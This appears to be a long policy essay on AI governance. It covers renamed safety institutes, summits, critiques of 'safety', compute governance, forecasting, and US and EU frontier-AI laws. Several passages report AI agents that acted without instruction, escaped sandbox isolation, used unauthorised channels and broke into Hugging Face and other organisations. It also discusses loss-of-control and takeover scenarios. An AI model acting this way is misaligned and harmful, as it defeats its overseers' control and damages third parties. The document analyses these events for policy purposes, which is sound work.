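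Much of the testing continued. The centre would still make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluate their models, concentrating on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". A taskforce that tests AI for national security dangers had begun under the old name, and NIST reports that it had grown to more than ten agencies by May 2026.

But the centre's tasks no longer included individual rights, and several commercial and diplomatic tasks replaced them. The centre became industry's main contact in the government. It would compare American AI with that of adversaries, look for hidden malicious behaviour in foreign systems, and oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

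Observers disagreed about this change. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, Chris MacKenzie welcomed the continuation of the institute's core mission on behalf of the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation. Carvao (2025), writing for Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability and towards speed and global competitiveness. Both were largely right, because the tests largely continued but their purpose changed. An agency that must both promote and examine an industry has a reason to examine it less strictly, even if every test stays the same.

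The consortium brought together more than 280 companies, universities and other organisations to work on guidelines and measurement. It began with five working groups, on managing the risks of generative AI, synthetic content, capability evaluations, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and safety and security. In March 2025, long before the consortium changed its name, Will Knight reported in *Wired* that a new agreement for members no longer listed "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness" among the skills expected of them, and included a request to prioritise reducing "ideological bias".

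In May 2026 NIST renamed the consortium the NIST AI Consortium and reorganised it into six task groups. NIST said the consortium would continue some of its earlier work but concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, including the use of American AI. Existing members had to sign an amendment accepting the new direction.

The new groups are less of a break from earlier work than that suggests. One restarts work on chemical and biological security, another develops tools for assessing AI's risks and impacts, and others draft standards for testing. A group called Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations still works on bias, but it aims to make language models reliable enough for intelligence analysts rather than to protect people who apply for loans.

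### From Bletchley to Delhi

The international summits also dropped "safety" from their names. The 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park was mainly about the dangers of the most advanced models. South Korea's meeting in May 2024 was called the AI Seoul Summit, and it added innovation and inclusion to the agenda alongside safety. France held the AI Action Summit in February 2025, with sessions on public-interest AI, work, culture, trust and global governance. India's AI Impact Summit followed in New Delhi in February 2026, where "Safe and Trusted AI" was one of seven themes.

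At the Paris summit, the US vice-president, JD Vance, said he had not come to talk about AI safety, "which was the title of the conference a couple of years ago", but about AI opportunity. The work changed too. Safety had been the reason for the meeting and was now one item on a long agenda, partly because many countries cared more about getting access to AI than about controlling its most extreme risks.

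At Bletchley, governments agreed to commission a scientific review of the risks, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The review became the *International AI Safety Report*, which still has "safety" in its title. Editions came out before both the Paris and Delhi summits, and Kyle cited the report to explain why a *security* institute should worry about the models themselves.

This dispute would be hard to follow in Chinese, in which the word *anquan* means both safety and security. A translator can use the same Chinese name for the British institute before and after its renaming in February 2025. The ambiguity makes it easier for governments to agree on a text, since each can read *anquan* as it likes, but it causes trouble when they have to carry out what they agreed. A promise to cooperate on AI *anquan* might concern accidents, hackers or the state's control of political information,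 which Chinese officials also treat as a matter of *anquan*.

Negotiators can avoid the term "AI safety" by naming the specific danger. In November 2024, for example, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

### Has "safety" come back?

On 29 September 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" or "AI" with "super intelligence" or "SI", as far as the law allows. The order, reproduced in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the new term the same legal meaning as the old one for now. Federal documents may therefore apply it to systems as simple as a spam filter, whereas Bostrom used the word for a mind far beyond any human's. The American centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence,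 or CAISSI.

The language of safety returned that day in an accord signed by Trump and the leaders of six technology companies, under which each company is responsible for developing its technology "safely". According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the companies promised to monitor the "alignment" of their models and to meet about improving "the safety of their systems". An executive order in June had instead set a policy of promoting "AI innovation and security" (Federal Register, 2026). The accord is voluntary, and NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that it contains no penalties and doesn't specify who will choose the outside auditors.

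Safety has returned as a subject more clearly than the word "safety" has. In October CAISSI and two security agencies issued voluntary practices for incidents in which AI agents act without instruction and undermine their operators' controls, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) covers harm from malfunctions and unintended actions as well as attacks on AI systems, a distinction safety engineers have made for decades. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* explains that NIST is also considering separate guidance for the two kinds of incident, because a system can do damage without being hacked.

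The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) found in November that the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research. One director lost the job within days of being hired in April, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's budget. Former officials told the news agency that staff now report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed an earlier report that the administration planned to move three senior officials there.

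Some people hope that being closer to the president will bring the centre influence and money. Critics fear that the White House will soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Neither group can check whether it is right because the centre isn't publishing any findings, and that matters more than its name.

### The case for security

Supporters of the security definition, which limits the state's role to demonstrable national-security dangers, can argue that these dangers are testable. Testers can give a model a computer network to break into and see whether it succeeds, or have biologists check whether its instructions for growing a virus would work. It is much harder to test whether a model damages democracy, and two honest officials may disagree about what would count as damage. A small agency that sticks to what it can measure is more likely to produce results that companies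 and other governments accept.

There are also tests that only a state can run. DSIT argued this in 2023, before the change of name, on the grounds that evaluations bearing on national security need access to very sensitive knowledge. A university can't compare a chatbot's answers with classified research on nerve agents, for example, though it can study bias in hiring software.

There is also a political argument for a narrower remit. Almost everyone in both American parties wants to keep biological weapons from terrorists, but the parties disagree bitterly about bias and misinformation. MacKenzie credited the centre's survival in 2025 to support from lawmakers of both parties, industry and the public. An institute with a wider remit might not have survived, and its work on weapons would then have ended too.

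This is a good case for giving one agency a narrow job, but a weaker one for defining the state's whole task that way, mainly because of the word "demonstrable". In 2025, cybersecurity testers could have measured whether OpenAI's models were *able* to break into a company like Hugging Face. Whether a thousand agents would do so without being told was a separate question, and nobody had demonstrated that danger on such a scale before July 2026. The federal practices for such incidents came out about three months later. Waiting for a demonstration may be acceptable if the first incident does modest damage, but it would be a terrible policy for a danger that kills a great many people the first time.

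### Harms without an owner

Critics of the renamings worry about what the new remit leaves out. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, was "deeply concerned" that Britain's AI Security Institute had dropped its focus on bias, according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Kyle answered that other programmes had taken on that work. But a grant competition pays people to invent remedies for bias, while the AI Security Institute has access to leading models and the staff to test them. If nobody with that access looks for bias, the remedies may be aimed at the wrong systems.

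A focus on security can also miss ordinary accidents. Suppose a hospital's AI misreads a patient's notes and recommends ten times the right dose. A security agency has little reason to investigate, because there is no attacker or weapon. A medical regulator may investigate, but it will see one product in one hospital, and the fault could lie in a model that hundreds of other products use.

In its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), the AI Now Institute criticised the change on different grounds. It objected to the UK institute's partnership with a defence laboratory as a sign that Britain was turning towards military uses of AI, and argued that the most advanced models have weaknesses that would themselves endanger national security.

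Heidy Khlaaf and Sarah Myers West, both of AI Now, develop this argument in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025). In nuclear power and defence, engineers must show that a system stays below a risk threshold, the highest level of risk that society has agreed to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that AI has no agreed thresholds, and that AI companies and "AI safety" organisations have replaced established methods with vaguer ones of their own. They call this "safety revisionism" and say that these groups have justified it by invoking an arms race and speculative existential risks. As a result, armed forces may adopt models that would fail the standards for any other military equipment.

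Khlaaf and Myers West are right that testing what a model could do for an enemy shows very little about how often it will fail the side using it. Their remedy is harder to carry out, because the established methods don't transfer easily to large language models. They could reply that armies therefore shouldn't rely on such models where mistakes kill people. That position is consistent, but a government that fears its rivals will use the models anyway is unlikely to adopt it.

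### People who reject the label altogether

Accelerationists think AI should develop as fast as possible. The investor Marc Andreessen made their case in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), which lists "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics" among the ideas that hold back progress. He argued that slowing AI down causes deaths that a more advanced AI could have prevented.

Delay does have downsides, and people who propose a pause should take them into account. But accidents cause delay too. OpenAI had to stop some of its training in 2026 because of what its agents had done. Aviation became a mass industry partly because crashes became rare. The argument against delay also assumes that any harm from going too fast can be repaired later, which people worried about extinction deny.

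Others on the "tech right", the technology investors and executives allied with Trump, suspect that companies asking for safety rules are acting out of self-interest. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to win regulations that would hurt its smaller competitors. Vance had raised the same suspicion about large companies in Paris. The suspicion is fair to raise about any company that wants to be regulated, since large firms can comply more easily than small ones. But it doesn't settle whether the danger is real, and academics with nothing to sell have given the same warnings. Lawmakers can also exempt small developers from the rules.

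Many conservatives hear "safety" as a polite word for censorship. Social media companies called the teams that removed posts "trust and safety", and AI companies gave conservatives new grounds for complaint. In February 2024 Google stopped its Gemini model from making pictures of people after it had drawn Second World War German soldiers as Black and Asian. But AI safety also includes work unrelated to politics, such as testing whether a model can help make a nerve agent, so conservatives have good reason to ask which kind of safety a developer means but less reason to reject both kinds.

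Libertarians fear that controlling AI would concentrate power. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued in 2023 that attempts to control AI worldwide could be more dangerous than AI itself, because they would require an authority with enormous powers of surveillance. People who use the catastrophic-risk definition should take this seriously, since a permanent dictatorship is one of the catastrophes they want to prevent. However, calling the work "security" makes the problem worse, because the label can justify secrecy, and citizens can more easily check a safety agency that publishes its results. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice told the Associated Press that the administration was treating model safety as a national security matter that needs secrecy and executive discretion.

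Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep-learning team, wrote in a letter in his newsletter, *The Batch*, at the time of the Paris summit that "AI safety" implies the technology itself can be unsafe, when only its applications can. He compared AI to an electric motor, which can drive a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. It would be strange to ask whether the motor itself is safe. Ng prefers "responsible AI" because it puts the duty on the people who build each application.

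The comparison with a motor works well for a model that only answers questions. It works badly for the agents of July 2026, which caused harm during a test of their abilities, before anyone had put them into a product. Motors do not act on their own in this way. Ng's term, "responsible AI", has not avoided politics either, since it disappeared from the consortium's agreement along with "AI safety".

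Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists then both at Princeton, object less to the term than to the view of the future behind it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they argue that AI will change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations are slow to adopt new tools even when inventors produce them quickly. They doubt that making models refuse harmful requests can prevent much misuse. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether the sender will attach a malicious link, so they think the best defences against fraud are in email filters and browsers. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make society more resilient, and they oppose drastic measures such as restricting who may build powerful models.

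The July incident supports part of each side's argument. Hugging Face shut the intruders out with its own defences, the kind of resilience that Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. But slow adoption gave no protection, because the agents could act without any customer adopting them. Kapoor also still supports testing for safety. He told the Associated Press that there is no standard way yet to test how safely agents act, even for a job as simple as booking a flight, where an agent may buy the right ticket but make a serious mistake on the way.

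### What the public hears

Kyle wrote that "security" would bring the British institute "into line with public expectations", but cited no survey. American opinion on AI itself is clearer. The Hindustan Times reported a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71% of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. Lutnick's promise to free innovators from standards therefore conflicted with the views of most of the public.

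The poll asked about rules and buildings, so it doesn't help anyone choose between the two words. A better test would describe the same agency to two randomly chosen groups, calling it a safety institute for one and a security institute for the other, and ask each group what they think it does and whether they would fund it. Both questions are needed because a name could win support while misleading people about the work. Someone who hears "security institute" might reasonably expect it to catch hackers, and be surprised that it also studies whether a chatbot can change people's votes.

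## Strategy research and forecasting

A government AI institute has to decide which dangers to test for, and that depends on where it expects the technology to go. Strategy researchers try to inform that expectation. Their work is the least directly tied to particular decisions of all the non-technical work.

Strategy researchers study what *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* calls "strategic parameters", the features of the world that determine which actions would help. These include how soon advanced AI will arrive, how many developers will be able to build it, and how well laws can restrain them. Policy and governance work builds on the answers by choosing measures and making them effective.

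In practice, strategy researchers pick a goal, such as keeping the most capable models away from terrorists, and tactical researchers look for a plan to achieve it. Policy specialists turn the plan into a text that a minister or company could adopt, advocates persuade one to adopt it, and civil servants or company staff carry it out. People at later stages also inform the earlier ones. For example, an advocate who discovers that no agency could enforce a rule can save researchers from refining it.

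Strategy questions can be quite narrow. A researcher might estimate how much computation a human brain performs, because that affects when machines could match it, which in turn affects whether it is worth spending ten years training new experts. Few ideas from this kind of research have become rules in force. The idea of controlling AI through computing power did, at least for a while.

### Computing power as a point of control

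Making an AI model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power, or "compute". A government that wants to influence AI development needs some control over at least one of them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) argues that compute is the best one to target.

Their argument starts from the importance of compute. The amount that developers used to train notable models doubled about every six months from 2010, growing about 350-million-fold in 13 years. Chips improved much more slowly. The computation a dollar could buy doubled about every two years, so most of the growth came from companies buying more chips. They bought more because a model's errors on its training task fall fairly predictably as compute, data and model size increase.

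Compute is also detectable. A leading developer in 2024 needed tens of thousands of specialised chips, in a building that could cost billions of dollars and draw as much power as tens of thousands of American homes. Such buildings show up in satellite images, and somebody has to approve their electricity supply. But the images can't show what the chips are doing, and most large data centres do ordinary computing. To find out whether a data centre is being used to train an AI, a government needs the owner to report on its customers.

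Compute is excludable, meaning whoever holds a chip can stop others from using it. Data and algorithms are much harder to withhold because anybody can copy them. In the 1970s the American government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm.

Computing power can also be measured, because inspectors can count chips and look up their speed, whereas nobody has a good measure of how much talent a laboratory has.

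All of this is easier because few companies make the hardware. When Sastry and colleagues wrote, the Taiwanese firm TSMC manufactured most of the world's advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch firm ASML could build, and Nvidia designed more than 90% of the processors that data centres use for AI.

Sastry and colleagues expected governments also to regulate how people use finished models, but thought this would be inadequate for the worst dangers. Running a single copy of a trained model may take only a few dozen chips, and thieves can take copies out of any regulator's reach. A model could also do harm before its developer releases it to customers. That looked speculative in 2024, but it happened to Hugging Face in July 2026.

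The idea entered American law shortly before the paper came out, through Executive Order 14110 of October 2023. The order required companies to report the location and total power of large computing clusters. It also required them to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences, since those models might help somebody design a weapon. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but other laws still use compute thresholds.

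### What weakens the argument now

Better algorithms are the most obvious problem with using training compute to decide which models developers must report. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, attributed about half of AI progress to them. If the computation needed for a given ability halves every year, a model that took 10²⁶ operations when a law came into force would take an eighth of that three years later, and its developer would no longer have to report it. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* therefore calls training compute a potentially "unstable proxy" for the abilities that lawmakers care about.

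Sastry and colleagues replied that efficiency gains make it cheaper to match the abilities of earlier models, but that the best models will still need enormous amounts of compute as long as making models bigger keeps improving them. This is a good answer to concerns about who will build the first superintelligence but a poor one to concerns about biological weapons, because a model that can help make such a weapon stays just as dangerous after better models have overtaken it.

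Developers also now get much of their progress from computation after the initial training. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, lists reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for success, and "test-time compute", which lets a model reason for longer before it answers. A threshold on training compute can include reinforcement learning but misses the longer reasoning. Two models with the same training compute may therefore differ greatly in what they can do. Compute still matters, since long reasoning by thousands of agents needs many chips. But a regulator would have to monitor how customers use data centres all year round, which is more intrusive than checking a few large training runs.

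Some dangerous systems need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than people can, took less than a hundredth of the computation of GPT-4. Researchers removed the safety training from one of Meta's public models with a single processor and $200. Developers may also learn to split one training run among many small data centres. Countries cut off from the best chips have a strong incentive to smuggle them or build their own supply chain.

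The argument therefore applies less widely than it did in 2024, but it still holds for its main target, the handful of companies at the frontier. If it succeeded, an authority that decides who may use large computers would hold a great deal of power and could abuse it, a danger that Sastry and colleagues discuss at length.

### Scenarios

Other strategy researchers start from entire future scenarios instead of a single intervention. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) describe four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. Both are on MIRI's governance team, which bases its preference for a global halt on this paper. They rate each scenario on four dangers, the last of which is that a harmful regime or set of values becomes permanent.

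| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Bad lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch and Halt | Low | Low | Low | Mid |
| US National Project | High | Low | High | High |
| Light-Touch | High | High | Mid | Mid |
| Threat of Sabotage | Mid | Low | High | Mid |

The "Off Switch" is the technical, legal and institutional means to shut down dangerous AI projects anywhere in the world. A halt to such projects would come later and might last for decades. In the national project, the American government races to build superintelligence and uses it to control AI development everywhere. Light-Touch is roughly the present arrangement, with companies in charge. In the last scenario, progress is slow because great powers threaten to sabotage one another's projects. That requires security strong enough to keep out terrorists but weak enough for rival governments to monitor the projects and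 interfere with them.

Barnett and Scher prefer the halt because they think loss of control is the default result of building superintelligence soon, and that only a halt gives researchers the decades they may need. The national project succeeds only if the United States keeps its lead, avoids a war, prevents theft, aligns the system, and then does not misuse the power it gains.

The ratings are the two researchers' own judgements, and they seem to treat the scenarios unevenly. The researchers rate the national project badly because it might fail, but rate the halt as if it would hold. They list the halt's main drawback, the difficulty of implementing it, separately, and it does not raise any of the four ratings. If one country secretly broke the halt, the least careful developer could end up in the lead.

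Barnett and Scher's more modest request is easier to defend. They want governments to build the off switch now and decide later whether to use it. Someone who doubts that AI will escape control might still want one in case terrorists get hold of a dangerous model. But the switch would work largely through controls on chips, so it has the same weaknesses as the argument about compute. Barnett and Scher know this, and list whether compute governance is viable among their most important open questions.

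In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) tell a single story in much more detail. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, uses AI to speed up its own AI research. In early 2026, a week of research with AI achieves as much as a week and a half without it, a multiplier of 1.5. The multiplier reaches ten during 2027, while China tries to catch up by stealing OpenBrain's models. The team wrote the story one period at a time, threw it away and started again, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people.

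*AI 2027* has two endings, a "race" and a "slowdown". Rodriguez and Cox summarise the outcomes as human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. A post on MIRI's website, *Thoughts on AI 2027*, praised the work but found only the race ending realistic, because the slowdown relied on "wildly optimistic miracles".

Adding detail to a scenario makes it less likely to come true. If a scenario makes ten independent claims and each has an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is about 11%. Eli Lifland accepted this trade-off in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), but thought that working through specific hypotheses was valuable even when a particular one was unlikely. That seems right, provided readers treat the story as an exercise. The team considered 2027 the *most likely* single year for superhuman AI to arrive, and their median dates were later, but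 many people took the title as a prediction that it would arrive in 2027. A forecaster can give 2027 a 15% chance, more than any other year, and still think the date will more likely than not be after 2030.

In July 2026 the team's nonprofit, the AI Futures Project, followed this with a recommendation, *AI 2040*, in which the American and Chinese governments act together to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan includes a verified slowdown and would have companies disclose everything except the models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The project then published proposals for American regulation in August, and Daniel Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee in September. Vice President Vance had read *AI 2027*, but none of this is evidence of whether the forecasts are good.

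### The forecasting record

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated it the most. AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders slightly overestimated it, and what they promised within six months tended to arrive in six to 18 months.

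| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Todd: AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters: AI completes three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 | April 2026 |
| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic reach $90 billion in combined annualised revenue by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
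| AI researchers (median, December 2024): AI solves a problem on the level of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd had predicted more progress than most on both tests. He blames two mistakes. Progress had sped up in 2024, and he expected it to fall halfway back to the older, slower trend. He also misread test scores, overlooking that on the curve progress tends to follow, a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as one from 10% to 20%.

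*AI 2027* did comparatively well. Todd estimates that real progress has been 70–90% as fast as in the story, although the story underestimated revenue. It had its leading company earning $38 billion a year by September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. The AI Futures Project's own estimate of the pace, made in February, was lower, at about 65%, partly because the project had overestimated how much AI was already speeding up research in early 2025.

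Forecasters don't always expect too little. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that the median answers to a survey were about right on most tests. They predicted a score of 40% on FrontierMath by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%, but they were 20 percentage points too low on a hacking test. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* reports that forecasters in an earlier competition underestimated test scores but overestimated growth in compute and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators. Most of the forecasters Todd examined were also right that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now. A single surprise, the faster trend, probably explains most of the five misses in his table, so they are not independent failures.

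The critic Gary Marcus argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that predictions of imminent AGI were far off the mark and helped the companies they were meant to restrain, by persuading governments that AI was vital to national survival. The first charge looks weaker now. Todd recalls that when Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, predicted AI's success in mathematics in July 2025, Marcus called it "pure fantasy". The second charge deserves more attention. Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock, who complains that such forecasts treat officials as game pieces who respond sensibly to careful arguments, and leave out impulsiveness, bad faith and petty rivalries. Even a scenario that predicts the technology correctly can misjudge what a frightened or ambitious government will do after reading it.

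### Plans that depend on forecasts

If forecasts are this uncertain, tying a plan to a date is risky. A government could instead write a rule that takes effect when a model can, say, break into a well-defended network without help. But this only works if the preparations are finished in time, and models can improve quickly. The best score on FrontierMath rose from 40% to 94% in about nine months. If a regulator takes two years to set up, the government would have to start long before a test shows it is needed, and choosing when to start requires a forecast.

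Acting early also has drawbacks. People who expect superintelligence within a few years have little reason to fund a doctoral student or a slow programme of basic research, and if they are wrong, they will have given up useful work. MIRI turned away from alignment research partly because of a similar judgement about timing. Measures that are useful however fast AI develops, such as a system for reporting incidents, are safer choices for someone who doubts the forecasts.

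The record also doesn't cover the forecasts that matter most to the larger plans. Anyone can check a predicted test score within a year or two, but *AI 2040* depends on the United States and China making a deal and keeping it for a decade. Correctly predicting FrontierMath scores is very little evidence that someone is right about such a deal.

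## Laws and international rules

Lawmakers have to decide which companies a rule covers and what obliges those companies to act, but they don't have to agree on when superintelligence will arrive. The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on the most capable AI models, but the US Congress has not. Most of these laws make developers disclose how they deal with serious dangers, and few let officials stop a model.

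### Which models the laws cover

The usual trigger is the amount of computing power a developer uses to train a model, which officials can measure more easily than ability. A standard estimate is:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and four to work out how to adjust the parameters. A model with 1 trillion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹² × 1.5 × 10¹³, or 9 × 10²⁵, operations.

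According to the European Commission's *Article 51*, regulators applying the EU's AI Act presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) covers "frontier models", which take more than 10²⁶ operations to train, according to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). Training a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore create duties in Europe but not in California.

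Later training could push the model over SB 53's threshold. The law counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run, so adding a little more than a ninth of the original computation would be enough. The formula can also overstate the computation, because many large models use only some of their parameters for each token. If this one used a tenth of them, its training would take 9 × 10²⁴ operations, which is below both thresholds, even though the model would still have a trillion parameters in total.

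A fixed compute threshold also becomes outdated. Mondaq's *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems* reports that a handful of models exceed 10²⁶ operations today, but that analysts expect about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Many of those will no longer be at the frontier, while more efficient models may become dangerous without reaching the threshold.

The EU can change its compute threshold more easily than California can. The Commission can amend the threshold without a new act of parliament and can designate a model that falls below it. The European Commission's *Recital 111* describes training compute as only one of the "relevant approximations" of what a model can do. In California, an earlier version of the bill let the attorney general change which developers it covered, but an analysis by the California State Assembly records that legislators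 removed this power. Instead, the state's Department of Technology will recommend changes every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and these will take effect only if the legislature passes them.

### How the laws define danger

SB 53 defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

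- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The law uses the catastrophic-risk definition of safety and adds numerical thresholds. These are far below extinction, but the wording leaves out some of the catastrophes that worry people who use that definition. It requires a single incident, which excludes gradual disempowerment. The law also exempts the federal government's lawful activity, so it would not cover a president who lawfully used obedient AI to become impossible to remove from office.

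Developers must report a "critical safety incident", which is defined more narrowly than the phrase suggests. The term covers theft of or tampering with a model's weights that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized, and loss of control of a model that kills or injures someone. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get round controls or monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk.

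The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and did modest damage, so only the rule on deception could apply. OpenAI's agents did get around their isolation and exchange messages over unauthorised channels. OpenAI could argue that escaping a sandbox isn't deception, or that it was running a hacking test at the time. California's attorney general could answer that the test was meant to elicit attacks on practice targets, not on OpenAI's own controls. Either side might win, and a reporting rule that leaves such a well-known case uncertain has a serious defect. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing the law, lists adequate reporting of serious incidents among the things California still has to secure.

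New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act copies these definitions almost word for word and so adopts the same meaning of safety (New York State Senate, *S. 8828*).

The EU uses the term more broadly. Developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a code of practice, which has a chapter called "Safety and Security". CSET explains that signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber abilities; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety and fundamental rights. A chatbot that covertly changed millions of votes would therefore be a safety problem under the EU code, but probably not under California's law.

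That brings the chapter close to the all-harms definition. However, the *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) limits the chapter to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. It doesn't cover the AI systems that companies build from those models, so a biased hiring program falls under other parts of European law.

### Disclosure and incident reports

California places more duties on larger frontier developers. Every frontier developer must publish a basic report when it releases a new model and must not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they decide that a model is dangerous, what they do then, and how they deal with models that get around oversight during internal use. Every three months, they must send the state's Office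 of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from that internal use.

| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁶ | Above 10²⁵ |
| Usual deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | Depends on the harm; as short as 2 days |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

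Both states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* reports the European two-day deadline and says that signatories must send the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks before putting it on the market.

On 20 July, OpenAI linked its agents to that month's attack. If the attack counted as a critical safety incident, California's deadline for reporting it was 4 August. New York's would have been 23 July, but the New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) does not take effect until 1 January 2027. In both states the report goes to a state office, which does not have to pass it on to the victims. The Australian government, which learned in September about an intrusion in June, would therefore not necessarily have found out sooner under these laws.

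No Californian official routinely inspects the companies. The attorney general can sue a large developer that breaks its own framework, but the developer writes the framework, so it can reduce its legal exposure by promising less. To discourage this, the law requires a company to publish and justify any material change within 30 days. Whistleblowers may also help. The law protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents, while other employees rely on older, more general protections.

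Singer and colleagues defend this approach as a response to an "evidence dilemma", in which lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait. Disclosure lets lawmakers learn before they decide. But the public will learn less than officials, because the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law and the state will publish only anonymised totals.

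New York also requires a large developer to file a disclosure statement before it develops or operates a frontier model in the state. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contacts, not the results of its safety tests, so the requirement works more like a register than a licence.

### Europe's first cases

The Commission has been able to enforce the EU's duties on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and it may soon do so. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision might be delayed until January. The Commission confirmed only that it had asked for information and was assessing the replies.

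OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Anthropic's model Claude broke into the systems of three organisations during security tests. KultureGeek's *L'Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic* explains that Anthropic's testing partner, Irregular, had misconfigured the environment, so Claude had real internet access in what was supposed to be a simulation. Claude got in by fairly simple means, such as weak passwords.

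The AI Act exempts some research and development, and some lawyers think it covers only models already on the market. A Commission official told Punto Informatico (*Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*) that the rules don't apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

The official's reading makes sense for the victim, because a break-in does the same damage whether or not the model responsible is on the market. But it is an odd way to prevent break-ins, since the developer's duties would begin only after containment had failed. KultureGeek points to another basis for the case in Article 55, which requires providers of risky models to assess and reduce the risks of *developing* them. If courts accept that argument, a careless test could break the law even if no model escaped.

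### Audits, approval and the power to stop a model

SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use outside evaluators, but it doesn't require them to use any. Illinois was the first state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, in a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. The auditors check every year whether a company follows its own safety policy, so one with a weak policy can still pass.

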